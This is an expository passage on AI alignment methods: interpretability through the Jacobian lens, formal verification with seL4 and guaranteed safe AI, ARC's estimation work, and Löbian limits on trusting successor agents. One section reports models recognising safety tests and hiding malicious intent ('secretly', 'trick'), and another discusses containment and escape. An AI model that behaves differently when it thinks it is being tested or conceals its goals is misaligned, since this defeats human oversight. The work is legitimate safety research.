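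But the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to build a model. The agent need not use that information to plan, and the recovered probabilities describe the real environment, not the agent's beliefs about it. An agent with wrong beliefs could still choose well in the cases tested. Richens and colleagues can recover something like the agent's own model only if they assume that the agent has one and acts consistently with it.

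For the diamond machine, the method's biggest gap is that the inspector has to know the states in advance. The bets about the door, for example, refer to it being open or shut. The method can find out how likely an action is to produce a diamond if somebody can already tell which states contain diamonds, but it cannot find the concept of diamond in an unfamiliar model.

### When two models must share a concept

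The unfamiliar model may have no such concept. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one model's concepts must still be recoverable from another's.

A latent is an unobserved variable, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose Alice and Bob have different probabilistic models that make the same predictions about two observations. Each uses a latent that explains the whole connection between the observations, so once you know the latent, learning one observation doesn't help you predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Alice wants to be sure that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whichever one he uses.

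They proved that she can be sure if and only if her latent also satisfies a condition they call redundancy: either observation alone is enough to determine it. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is an approximate example. In a sealed container of gas that has settled down, you can measure the temperature from any reasonably large region. Once you know the temperature, learning the exact state of the molecules in one region gives you almost no information about those in a distant one.

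Bob's latent explains the whole connection between two regions of the gas, so it must contain all the information they share. Either region alone is enough to determine the temperature, so the temperature is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it too.

Alice needs redundancy because Bob could use the first observation as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because once you know the first observation, learning it again tells you nothing more about the second. If Alice's latent can always be worked out from Bob's, then it can be worked out from the first observation alone. The same argument applies to the second observation.

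Natural latents do not always exist. For example, two flips of a coin have none if the coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely. The second flip matches the first two-thirds of the time. The bias explains this correlation, but a single flip doesn't reveal the bias, and no other latent satisfies both conditions exactly.

The situation is better if each observation is a batch of 1,000 flips. The side that comes up more often in the first batch will almost always come up more often in the second, unless the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for the result of a single fair flip. An approximate version of their theorem shows that someone who knows only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty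 about which side that was. The same bound holds for any other latent that fully explains the connection between the batches.

This could help with the diamond machine when its model of physics changes. Suppose a crystal's structure is a natural latent for measurements at its two ends. If a new quantum model makes the same predictions about those measurements and fully explains how they are connected, it must also determine the structure, even if the model doesn't include atoms. The two models can differ in other ways. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use these conditions to check whether a concept is likely to survive future theories.

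However, people may know that the information is in the new model and still not know how to get it out. The product of two large prime numbers determines the primes, but factoring it may be far beyond any computer. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns information and puts no limit on the computation needed to extract it. The theorem also requires the two models to agree on how to divide the world into observations. Wentworth and Lorell do not show that the things people care about most, such as a good life, are natural latents, and these are much harder cases than temperature.

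### Reading current language models

Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that neural networks contain many concepts that people can recognise. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives a more detailed picture, based on Anthropic's language models.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, and changes it in a series of layers. A fixed calculation on the final vector then scores how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The model has no built-in calculation for translating the vectors in the middle layers into words.

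Gurnee and colleagues built one, which they call the Jacobian lens. They measured how a small change to a vector in a middle layer affects the final vectors at the same position and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. In symbols, the lens for layer ℓ is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is a vector in that layer and h_final is a vector in the last one. Multiplying a middle vector by J_ℓ and applying the usual final calculation produces a ranked list of words. These are the words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later, across many different texts. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt.

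The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted, but the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" in the middle layers, along with "halfway" and "done" as the count went on. In other texts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or had identified suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. When the researchers suppressed the part of the vectors that the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is better evidence than a readable list of words alone, because it shows that the model uses what the lens finds.

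During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words like "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In another model, which researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Testers who saw only the outputs would have missed these signs.

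The study comes from Anthropic, which made the models, although people can also look at readings from open models on a public website. Anthropic invited outside comments, including from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory that inspired the work. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), is based on several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, and the study changed partly in response to their questions. The commentary is useful criticism but not an independent replication.

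Unlike the method of Richens and colleagues, the lens doesn't require an inspector to list the possible states of the world in advance, because the labels come from the model's own vocabulary. Looking inside a system can also reveal knowledge that the system fails to act on. But the method of Richens and colleagues needs only the agent's choices, so it works even when a company keeps the weights secret. It also comes with a bound on the error.

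Neither method would let the diamond machine rank its futures. The lens could show that the word "diamond" is active, but that might mean a user has mentioned an engagement ring. It doesn't measure how much diamond a predicted future contains. The basic version also has entries only for single tokens, so it has none for "covalent bond", although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions that handle phrases.

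The lens also misses most of the features that the model represents, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. An inspector who sees "trick" in the readings has good reason to investigate, but she has no theorem for calculating how likely it is that the model is planning a trick when the word doesn't appear.

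## What could be proved about a general reasoner?

Measuring a network's internal activity can give us reason for suspicion, but a proof could give us stronger assurance, of the kind a wiring diagram gives about a microwave oven. People have proved claims this strong about some ordinary programs, at great expense.

### The seL4 kernel

Every operating system has a kernel, the part that decides which programs may use the processor, the memory and the devices. A mistake in the kernel can expose everything else on the machine. The designers of the seL4 kernel kept it very small, at about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and in 2009 they published a proof that the C code meets its specification.

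The specification describes what each request to the kernel should achieve, and the C code contains the detailed steps. For example, the specification might require that a message reaches its recipient and changes nothing else in memory. The researchers defined when a state of the running code matches a state in the specification. They then proved that if the two match before a request, they also match after it. So if they match when the kernel starts, they will still match after any number of requests in any order. The kernel therefore never crashes and never performs an operation that the specification forbids.

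A program called Isabelle checked every step of the proof, which has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Estimates of the labour depend on what they include. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives about 12 person-years and a cost of about $350 per line of code. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives about 22 person-years for the verification. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, gives a total of about 25 person-years, which includes design and new tools.

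Larger systems would need disproportionately longer proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites evidence that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If so, a specification ten times as long needs a proof 100 times as long. Engineers can avoid much of this growth by splitting the system into ten modules with simple connections and verifying each one separately, which needs only about ten times as much proof, but they have to design the system that way from the beginning.

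Re-verifying a system after a change also takes a lot of work. When the team gave seL4 a new way for programs to reply to messages, updating the proof took around a person-year. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported that they had still kept the proof up to date for almost a decade. A system that learns may change every day, so a useful proof about it would have to cover the learning procedure as well as the current version.

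The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly, and it did not cover the code that starts the machine. According to seL4, the project's proofs now extend to the binary code that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the hardware and the specification, which can leave something out, as Rabin's account of an attacker did. Trustworthy Systems compares the specification to a contract in which people may have said something they didn't mean.

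### Rice's theorem

Turing had shown that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever prints a 0. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, then no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. This rules out a checker that determines whether any program is safe, if safety is defined by what the program does. A checker can still count a program's lines, because length depends on how the program is written.

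Suppose somebody has a checker that is always right about whether a program will ever print a customer's password. For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T without printing anything and then prints the password. The new program prints the password only if T finishes, so anyone with the checker could find out whether T finishes.

No checker can do that for every T. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, then runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will finish and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker would be wrong about this program. Rice's proof uses the same construction for every other property, with a suitable action in place of printing the password.

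Like Turing's result, the theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. If T searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, then finding out whether the combined program leaks the password requires settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. But someone writing a banking program has no reason to include such a search. She can use loops that run a fixed number of times, keep the password away from the code that prints, and prove that the program does not leak it. The seL4 programmers made similar choices, such as avoiding parts of C that would have complicated the proof.

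People can also build a checker that accepts a program only if it comes with a valid proof of safety. If the checker's rules are sound and its assumptions hold, it never accepts an unsafe program. But it rejects some safe programs because nobody could find a proof for them.

### The claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the theory of computation in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; final journal version 2021) to argue that strict containment is impossible. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a universal Turing machine can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require a procedure that determines in advance whether running a given program would harm people. Replacing "printing the password" with "harming people" in the argument above proves that no such procedure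 exists.

The proof is correct, but it applies to a procedure that must judge every possible program. People who want a safe system can choose which system to build and refuse any design that comes without a proof of safety. The theorem matters more to someone who must judge a program written by an unknown or hostile author. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also disputes whether Rice's theorem applies in general to traits such as being contained. Whether a machine does harm depends on what it is connected to as well as what it computes.

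seL4 itself is a good counterexample to the broadest version of the claim. It can run any program at all, so nobody can predict in general what the programs on it will do. But its developers have proved that the kernel stops one program from writing to another's memory without permission, whatever either of them computes. They did not have to predict the program's behaviour to limit its effects.

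This kind of limit works only for effects the kernel controls. A superintelligence confined to its own region of memory could still send messages through channels people left open, and no theorem about memory rules out that its readers might do what it suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues may therefore be right that containment would be extremely hard, but undecidability is not the main reason.

### Proofs about neural networks

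Neural networks are difficult to verify because training selects weights that work well, with no regard for whether anyone can prove things about them. A tiny network is enough to show the problem. It has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x − y) and h₂ = max(0, y − x).

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output, h₁ + h₂, never exceeds 1.5. The method that takes the least computation works out the range of each quantity in turn. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the method does not account for the two hidden units never both being positive.

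To use that fact, the engineer can split the problem into cases. If x is at least as large as y, then h₂ is 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, then h₁ is 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. In a larger network, every hidden unit may need its own split. With 300 units there could be 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90, so practical tools start with rough ranges and split only where those ranges are too loose to prove the bound.

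The 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with 300 hidden units each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A typical task is to prove that small changes to the pixels of one picture do not change its label, or that a controller never gives a certain command in certain situations. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, because even a large network may be easy to verify if only a few pixels can change.

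The best language models are far larger than any of these. A faster verification tool would not be enough to verify a general reasoner, because the tool also needs a formula for the property it has to prove. Such a formula is easy to write for the label of a picture, but nobody has one that separates harmful advice from good advice.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes proving claims about a system's effects on its surroundings. The proposal uses a world model to describe how the surroundings respond to the system's actions, and a safety specification to define which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee might be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

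Suppose an AI system decides every hour how much water to pump into a town's tank. The tank holds 100 units. The specification requires that it never overflows and never falls below 10 units. According to the world model, the town uses between 0 and 30 units an hour. If the tank contains L units and the system pumps in p, the level will stay within its limits in the worst case provided that

L + p ≤ 100 and L + p − 30 ≥ 10.

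A pump that can deliver 30 units an hour can satisfy both conditions whatever the level at the start of the hour. So a simple filter can check each decision and replace any that breaks either condition. If the tank starts within its limits, it stays within them for as long as the world model is correct, and nobody has to understand how the AI system chooses the amounts.

If firefighters draw 50 units in one hour, a tank that held 40 could run dry. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than is likely to happen. But to allow for a demand of 80 units an hour, the town would need a pump almost three times as powerful.

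For a general reasoner, the world model and the specification are the hard parts. If an AI system gives medical advice to millions of people, its world model has to include their bodies and how they respond to what they read, and its specification has to define harm. The diamond machine's specification only had to define carbon, and even that was difficult. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), even if a system's predictions are accurate, errors in memory, in judging outcomes or in feedback can lead to unsafe decisions.

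Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model does not have to be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the system's use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) adds that people may not have to write the model by hand. An agent could learn to predict its surroundings while building a simpler symbolic version of them that a verifier could use. Researchers already have methods for measuring how far such an abstraction differs from what it represents.

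This reply is convincing for water tanks, and perhaps for power grids, where engineers already have good models. People could ask a general reasoner to design a controller, and install the controller only if they could verify it. They would then have a proof about the controller, but not about a reasoner that talks freely to people or a successor as general as the reasoner that designed it.

### What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

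Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this proposal since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme whose first director was David Dalrymple. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade people that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers, like the filter on the water tank.

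ARIA has since changed much of the plan because AI improved faster than it expected. One part of the programme would have paid a specialist team to develop AI systems that could use the new tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he now expected general models to acquire most of these abilities anyway. He cancelled that part while teams were still preparing their applications, and ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof.

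ARIA later also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped to show that gatekeepers were much safer than letting people use general chat models directly, but this assumed that companies might not release high-risk AI openly, which ARIA by then considered false. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

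The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects will share £22 million, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has some reason for optimism, since seL4 and other verified components had already withstood sustained attacks by testers in an American defence programme, including attacks on a helicopter. ARIA changed focus after losing confidence that governments and companies would agree to require gatekeepers in time, so the change does not show that gatekeepers fail technically.

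### Can AI write the proofs?

ARIA's new strategy depends on AI making proofs much easier to produce. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small, reliable program can check it. In his 2025 interview, Dalrymple pointed out that requiring proofs also makes cheating harder, since code can't pass by handling only the cases in a test.

AI systems were already fairly good at small tasks of this kind in 2025. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, published that September, Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself. On an older Dafny test, the success rate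 had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year, so these figures probably underestimate what newer models can do.

Most of those programs were short. A kernel is much harder to verify, because its parts depend on one another and a change to one can invalidate proofs about many others. ARIA is funding its eight cybersecurity projects to find out whether AI can help with production-grade software and hardware.

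Even if it can, people will still have to check the specifications. Someone might require a sorting program to return names in alphabetical order but forget to require that it return the names it was given. A program that always returned an empty list would meet that specification, and an AI could easily prove that it did. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people's trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people find mistakes in them.

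Ammann doubts that anyone can find a conventional proof for some neural networks, such as one that keeps a power grid stable. She proposes a different kind of evidence, called a certificate. A pendulum with friction always comes to rest because its energy keeps falling. Similarly, if an AI can find a quantity that keeps falling while the network controls the grid, the grid must settle too. Finding this quantity may be very hard, but checking that it always falls can be much easier.

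### Estimates that presume independence

Proving things about a large network may be too hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, is trying to develop a weaker kind of argument that is still based on the network's weights. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a common habit in mathematics. If you know the averages of X and Y but nothing about how X and Y are related, you can estimate the average of XY by multiplying the two averages, then revise the estimate if you learn of a connection.

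One of their examples is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for all numbers up to a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

But the two numbers are related. Both are odd half the time, while independence would give a quarter, so the estimate should double to about 12,500. Neither number is a multiple of 3 in one case out of three, while independence would give 4/9, so the estimate then falls by a quarter to about 9,400. The same reasoning about multiples of 5 reduces it to about 8,800, and continuing through the larger primes brings it to about 8,250, compared with the true number of 8,169.

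The first correction was valid but made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen sometimes with any method of this kind. They want to find a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a question and a set of arguments and always returns its best guess. They listed six properties it should have, such as accepting ordinary proofs and not changing its guess when someone repeats an argument. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

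A confident estimate can be completely wrong. The same method first predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million that differ by 1. There is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Similar connections occur in neural networks. If the inputs to the two-unit network above are random, each hidden unit has an average value of 1/6, so the presumption of independence puts the average of their product at 1/36. The product is always 0, because the two units are never positive together. If an estimator missed a connection like this in a powerful AI system, it could badly underestimate the chance of a disaster.

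### ARC's results so far

ARC's first substantial result about neural networks came in May 2026. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple networks with random weights and estimated their average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run a network on many inputs and average the results. Wu and colleagues instead made their estimate without running the network. They started with the averages and correlations of the inputs, calculated how the first layer would change them, and continued layer by layer to the output.

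More accurate versions also track how far the values in each layer depart from a bell curve. The most complicated departures matter less in wider networks. In a network with n units in each layer, a calculation that tracks statistics up to order K has a squared error roughly proportional to 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues proved that, for high accuracy and a fixed number of layers, their best method eventually needs only about 1/n as much computation as sampling.

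Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests the method on networks 256 units wide. For the same amount of computation, its squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. The comparison measures computation in arithmetic operations, but the unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

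The most important result for safety was about rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the network would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as running the network on 5,700 inputs. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, the typical error was below 30%. Someone who simply ran the network on 5,700 inputs would have a 99% chance of never seeing such an event, and so of estimating its probability as zero.

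All this depends on the weights being random. Training gives a network structure, and the presumption of independence fails when structure goes unnoticed. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, because it covers a network before training. ARC still needs a way to update the estimate after each round of training, which it expects to be much harder. Some evidence on small trained networks comes from a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, in which an ARC researcher reported that methods based on a model's internal workings beat simple sampling on language models with one to four layers.

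The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to follow the whole of training because inspecting the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were like that, nobody could read its structure from them. One of ARC's researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

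Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has an explanation. But he thinks finding the explanation is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance it will find out within six to twelve months.

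*ARC's research agenda*, a 2026 critique, describes the work on random networks as the agenda's only concrete result so far. Even a perfect estimator of a disaster's probability would need a precise definition of the disaster. An ARC researcher, in his account of the agenda, says its most neglected part is the question of what to align a system to.

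## Why can a reasoner not simply trust a successor that reasons as it does?

A proof about one version of a reasoner does not cover the next version. If a reasoner can rewrite itself or build a successor, someone or something has to approve each new version before it takes over. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably build a general reasoner that later improved itself or built something better, rather than design a superintelligent system directly. The safety of the final system would then depend on how well the first one judged its successors.

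### The Vingean principle

Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Engineers could use existing verification tools to make sure the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying the general would be a different problem, because it has far more freedom to act and can devise strategies nobody expected.

A parent agent has the same difficulty with a smarter successor. It can't check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves.

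People can know something useful about a smarter agent even when they can't predict its particular actions. A beginner can't predict Deep Blue's moves, because if she could, she would play chess as well as it did. But she can be confident that it will beat her. Reasoning of this kind about a smarter agent is called Vingean reflection. The parent needs to conclude that the successor's actions, whatever they turn out to be, will achieve the parent's goal.

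Since an agent's changes to itself call for very high confidence, Soares and Fallenstein started with agents that use formal logic.

### An agent that acts only on proof

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, describes a simple model of such an agent. The agent has a goal G and a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic with some axioms about the agent's surroundings. It takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves G. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether this agent could approve a successor built on the same plan. They called agents that can do this tiling agents, because the design repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. MIRI said the draft formalized a toy version of stable self-modification, and did not claim that it solved the real problem.

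Suppose a program controls a greenhouse, with the goal of never letting the temperature fall below 5°C. It is considering handing control to a new program that plans much better and would use less fuel. The new program reasons with the same theory T as the old one. It takes an action b only if T proves "b keeps the greenhouse warm". If it finds no such proof, it leaves the heaters on, which the old program already knows to be safe.

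The old program might try to reason as follows:

1. If the new program takes action b, then T proves "b keeps the greenhouse warm".
2. If T proves "b keeps the greenhouse warm", then b keeps the greenhouse warm.
3. So whatever action the new program takes will keep the greenhouse warm.

The old program can establish the first line by reading the new program's code. The third line follows from the first two. The second line is the problem. The old program needs it for every action b, because it can't predict which action the new program will choose. Logicians write □φ for "T proves φ", so the second line has the form □φ → φ.

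Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So T can prove the second line only for actions that it already proves to be safe. If T proved the second line for opening all the vents on a freezing night, it would also prove that opening them keeps the greenhouse warm. A program that could prove its own theory reliable in this way would find a proof in favour of every action.

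Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with the added axiom "φ is false". Then T′ proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. T′ also proves that if T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T cannot cause a contradiction. T′ therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. So "φ is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

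The result is surprising because □φ → φ seems harmless. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates it with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim about prime numbers. A mathematician who doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true may still want to say that if arithmetic proves it, it is true. But if arithmetic could prove that conditional, it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

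Most mathematicians are confident that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, and a person with that confidence could approve the new greenhouse program. The old program can't, because it accepts only what T proves.

### Knowledge and belief

Logicians and game theorists often describe an agent by listing rules for what it knows. One common rule is that whatever the agent knows is true, and another is that the agent knows all the rules. Together, these rules imply that the agent knows its own knowledge is reliable, which is the step that caused trouble in the greenhouse.

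*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard systems of this kind become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences about its own knowledge. The usual systems for belief have the same problem. They allow an agent to have false beliefs, but the agent believes that it never believes a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem it must then believe one. The paper proposes two weaker systems that avoid the problem and still resemble the way people know and believe things. The obstacle is therefore not limited to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, although a program that doesn't use the rules of the standard systems need not run into it.

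### Weaker theories for each generation

A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom □φ → φ for every statement φ, where □ now means "T₀ proves". T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can complete the greenhouse argument for a successor that uses T₉₉, and that successor can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 generations the agent uses T₀ and can't approve any successor that relies on arithmetic as strong as its own.

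If the agent starts with T₁₀₀₀ and rewrites itself once an hour, it will run out of theories in about six weeks. Mathematicians can define theories above the whole series, such as one that contains all the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent that starts there can give its successor any theory in the series, however high, but that theory will have a finite number, so later successors will still run out.

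In practice the designers could start the agent with the theory numbered 10¹⁰⁰, and it would not run out. Even if it rewrote itself a billion times a second for a billion years, it would need only about 3 × 10²⁵ theories. The more serious problems appear much sooner. An agent that uses T₉₉ can't prove that T₁₀₀ is reliable, so it has no general reason to accept results that its own predecessor recorded. It also can't approve an exact copy of itself as a replacement when its computer is failing. Each generation may be better at finding proofs, but its theory supports fewer conclusions, and people would not expect a good reasoner to lose trust in its own earlier work just because it had become cleverer.

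### The procrastination paradox

An obvious way to avoid running out of theories is to use an endless descending series, in which each theory proves the next one reliable. Yudkowsky used an example about a button to show how this can go wrong.

An agent must press a button on some day, and it doesn't matter which. Pressing takes a little effort, so the agent waits whenever it can prove that the button will be pressed later. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's agent will either press the button or wait, and will wait only if it has a proof that some later agent will press it. If Tuesday's proofs are reliable, some agent will press the button in either case, so Monday's agent waits. Each later agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button.

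Each agent proves that a later one will press the button, and each is wrong. If the agents had to press it by Friday, Friday's agent could not leave it to a later one and would press it. Without a deadline, every agent relies on the next one's proof, and none of the proofs depends on anyone pressing the button.

A theorem of logic shows that if arithmetic can prove that every theory in an endless series proves the next one consistent, then all the theories are inconsistent. Agents can therefore trust an endless line of successors only if that trust is weakened in some way. The weaker trust should still let the greenhouse program hand over to its successor, but it should not let the button agent wait forever.

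### Two escapes from the countdown

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft contains two constructions that let a chain of agents continue without end. The first, due to Herreshoff, is an infinite descending sequence of theories, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. It uses a numbered list of every possible proof in standard set theory. T₁ contains Peano arithmetic and the axiom that, if the first proof on the list does not end in a contradiction, whatever T₂ proves is true. T₂ is built the same way, using the second proof and T₃, and so on.

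An agent that uses T₁ checks that the first proof doesn't end in a contradiction, and can then approve a successor that uses T₂ and checks the second proof. If set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the agents never find a proof that ends in a contradiction, so the chain never ends. No theory in the tower is weaker than Peano arithmetic.

The tower avoids the theorem about endless series because arithmetic can't prove that the tower has no end. However, each theory in the tower proves the false statement that set theory contains a contradiction somewhere down the list, so every agent is sure that the chain will stop one day. The theories are consistent if set theory is, but it is uncomfortable to base the safety of a powerful system on reasoning that proves something false.

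Benya Fallenstein proposed the second construction, parametric polymorphism. Programmers use this name for code that works the same way for many types of data. The construction uses a single theory with a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. Its special axiom is that if κ is greater than zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

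The greenhouse program now needs a slightly different goal, to keep the temperature above 5°C for the next κ hours. Suppose the new program will take over in an hour and uses the same theory. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than zero, the old program can use the fact that the new one will act only on a proof that the greenhouse will stay warm for κ hours after the handover. By the special axiom, such a proof implies that the greenhouse will stay warm for at least κ − 1 of those hours. The old program can check the hour before the handover itself, which brings the total to κ hours.

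The argument doesn't depend on the value of κ, so it works as well for a million hours as for ten. Every generation can use the same theory, with no loss of strength. But the method works only for goals of avoiding something. The button agent's goal would become "some agent presses the button within κ days". This is false when κ is zero, whereas an avoidance goal would be trivially true, so the argument can't start. On the whole this is good, because it prevents endless delay, but it also means that the agent can't leave a task to a successor without showing a definite deadline. The theory can never prove that κ is greater than zero, so it also never proves outright that its own conclusions are true.

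Nik Weaver, a mathematician, replied to the draft in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He called the two constructions "clever" but thought they had a "nonstandard flavor". He preferred to add a notion of assertibility to arithmetic, so that an agent could say there are good grounds for asserting a statement without claiming that it is true. Agents in his version act on this weaker judgement, and each can justify activating the next. He also described an easier case, in which the second agent may only think and the first does all the acting. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. That would be a sensible precaution, but it abandons the goal of building an independent successor.

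### An implementation in a proof assistant

In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a version of this reasoning in HOL4, a proof assistant like the Isabelle program that checked the seL4 proof. Their version used a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". To avoid contradiction, they built a mathematical model of HOL4's logic inside that logic and made sure that φ had the same meaning in the model as in the logic itself.

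Building the model required a large cardinal, an infinite number so large that standard set theory can't prove it exists. The theory that proves the principle is therefore stronger than the theory whose proofs it accepts, as Löb's theorem requires. To cover systems that replace themselves repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite sequence of large cardinals. They used a technique related to parametric polymorphism, with models of different sizes in place of the number κ.

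Their work showed that a computer can carry out this kind of reasoning in full detail, including parts that a paper proof might skip. Doing so requires assumptions that ordinary software verification does not need. The work provided a way to reason about successors, but it did not provide a general reasoner that could use it.

### Proofs of limited length

A real agent can search only for proofs up to some length, but this limit does not remove the obstacle. The parent would still have to list every proof the successor might find and check that none has a false conclusion. That is too many to check, since 50 different symbols can form about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols. The Vingean principle also rules out checking all the successor's possible reasoning in advance. The parent therefore needs a single argument that covers proofs of every length.

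Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It concerns a statement about a number k and a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. If a theory proves, for every k at once, that the statement is true whenever it has a proof within the limit, then the theory proves the statement for all sufficiently large k. So a general argument for trusting short proofs runs into the same difficulty as one for trusting all proofs.

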